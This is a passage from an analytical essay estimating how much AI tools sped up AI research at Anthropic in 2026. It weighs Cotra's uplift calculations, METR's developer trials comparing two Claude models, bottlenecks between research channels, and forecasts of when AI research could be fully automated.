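This step depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers have to be about 4 times as effective if the exponent is 0.7, about 6 times if it is 0.5, and about 21 times if it is 0.3. The requirement is so high at 0.3 because extra labour helps little when experiments are the main constraint. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives about 5 times, the same as Redwood Research's estimate of the uplift needed to double overall progress.

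The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. At the faster pace they use up ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at the old rate, so the extra effectiveness has to come from AI. Suppose that, for each extra year's worth of software progress, researchers have to be twice as effective to keep up the same pace. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, the company has made 15 months' worth of progress, nine months more than it would have made at the old pace. The required uplift then rises from about 6 to 10.5. Cotra's own estimate is about 10, though she calls it very uncertain.

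Because of the parallelisation penalty, an uplift of 10 is worth much more than ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to putting the researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

This estimate is far above the uplift of about 2 that fits the evidence from code output and staff surveys. Much of the gap could come from the starting figures. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different measurements, assuming that software supplies two thirds of normal progress and that the labour exponent is 0.5.

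| Overall pace compared with before | Uplift needed if AI caused all of the increase | Uplift needed if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 16 | 6.3 |

Squaring turns small differences in the measured pace into large differences in the required uplift. If the pace is 1.4 times what it was earlier and AI caused 80% of the increase, the required uplift is only 2. It also falls sharply if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew in step with AI's help. With Greenblatt's exponents, 2.5 times the labour and 2.5 times the compute would make software improve 2.5 times as fast. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, because much of the evidence for an uplift of 2 comes from the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had weaker models.

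### Staff estimates and a better experiment

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October 2026, some staff estimated their uplift to be as high as 12. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much deliberation.

The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's estimate could easily have been 4 or 20 with slightly different assumptions, so it would have agreed with a wide range of answers. People also find it hard to imagine doing their current job without AI. Someone who now completes 12 times as many small tasks may report an uplift of 12, even though many of those tasks weren't worth doing before.

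Trials that randomly take AI away from some developers would avoid this problem, but they have become difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with METR's second trial. Some developers refused to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who benefited most from it, so the trial would have understated the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied. Some participants ran several agents at once, so the researchers could no longer reliably measure how long each task took.

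METR has since tried a different design, in which everyone gets AI but some get a better model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

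This is a large difference between two models that were both useful, and it did not depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. The total uplift is unknown because nobody worked without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. Fable 5 would make them 12 times as fast only if Opus 4.6 made them nearly 7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff have stronger internal models, so their uplift could be higher. But the task was a small pilot with a clear score, the kind of work that suits AI best, so the uplift on a researcher's whole job would probably be lower.

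### Why the total can't be divided among the channels

An overall speed-up of 2 is not enough to identify its source. It could come from one channel that doubled the pace of progress, or from four that each made progress 19% faster, if their effects multiplied. METR published no figures for individual stages of model training, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that might have shown how much of the speed-up came from better methods.

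Even someone with all of Anthropic's data would have trouble dividing the credit, because the channels depend on each other. Suppose a team has enough staff to manage 10 experiments a week and enough chips to run 10. If an agent writes a faster kernel that halves the computing time each experiment needs, the chips could run 20, but the staff could still manage only 10. If agents instead helped the staff manage 20, the chips would still limit the team to 10. The team can run 20 only with both improvements, so there is no correct way to split the gain between them.

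A shortage in one place can also cancel large gains everywhere else. Suppose a company can write the code for 10 promising ideas a month, test 10 in small runs, and check 12 in near-frontier runs. If agents let it code 100 ideas and test 50, it can still confirm only 12 a month, an improvement of 20%. It would do better if agents used the small tests to choose which 12 to check, because this improvement in research taste would make the extra coding and testing valuable.

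METR's result is therefore some evidence that no single shortage has yet held back most of the gains at Anthropic. If experiments had been a hard limit, faster coding would hardly have changed the pace of progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the details behind this finding are redacted, and a limit that appears only after labour has grown much more could take more than a year to emerge.

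A company could learn more by giving different teams different kinds of help from AI agents. One team might use agents for coding but choose its own experiments, while another also took the agents' advice on what to test. Comparing the teams would show how much the advice added, though teams at the same company share discoveries, which would make the difference harder to measure.

### What forecasters expect next

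METR's estimate was higher than some well-informed people had predicted. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising. It had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 times in a later assessment.

Some forecasters now expect a fast takeoff within a year or two. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. AI 2027's speed-ups apply only to software progress, so the figure to compare them with is Cotra's 2 to 3 times, not METR's 2. Cotra's figure is still below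 the 5 times that AI 2027 forecasts from a superhuman coder.

Benjamin Todd gets similar dates from Anthropic's index of how much research work Claude does. If the index's recent growth continues, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of the year. The index covers only a few months, and its early growth probably came from the tasks easiest to hand over, so the last part of the projection is the least certain.

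These forecasts depend on how much more progress it takes to double the pace again. Suppose the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Starting from twice the old pace, the company would reach four times the old pace in about nine months and ten times in about 14 months. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the one before, reaching ten times would take about three and a half years. Both assumptions fit the one year of data, in which the pace roughly doubled.

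Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the result strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after that on a fixed stock of chips.

He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. The third link also looks slightly stronger, since some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find.

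The second link is harder to judge. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, under which faster growth in labour would make almost no difference. His argument assumes that the company's compute did not start growing faster too. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the evidence against those views is weaker. Davidson thinks compute could still become a serious limit later, which he had always found the most plausible version of the objection.

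The pace could also level off because part of the recent gain cannot be repeated. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches half, further growth has to come mostly from new chips. Anthropic's scores showed no slowdown up to October 2026, though the forecast period runs through 2027.

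If AI's help stopped growing, progress would also slow as new ideas became harder to find. Under the same assumption as in Cotra's third step, software progress at a company whose uplift stayed at 10.5 would fall from 2.5 times the old pace to about 1.7 times after a year and 1.4 times after two. Anthropic therefore needs steadily better AI to maintain its present speed. It has had this so far, and the 1.8-fold difference between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 suggests that the help was still growing quickly in 2026.

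Davidson expects that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even if it did not accelerate afterwards. That would be disruptive, but far too slow to compress years of progress into months. Anthropic's scores over the next year should help distinguish these possibilities. If the slope doubles again, the late arrival of reasoning models could not explain it, because Anthropic could get that boost only once.
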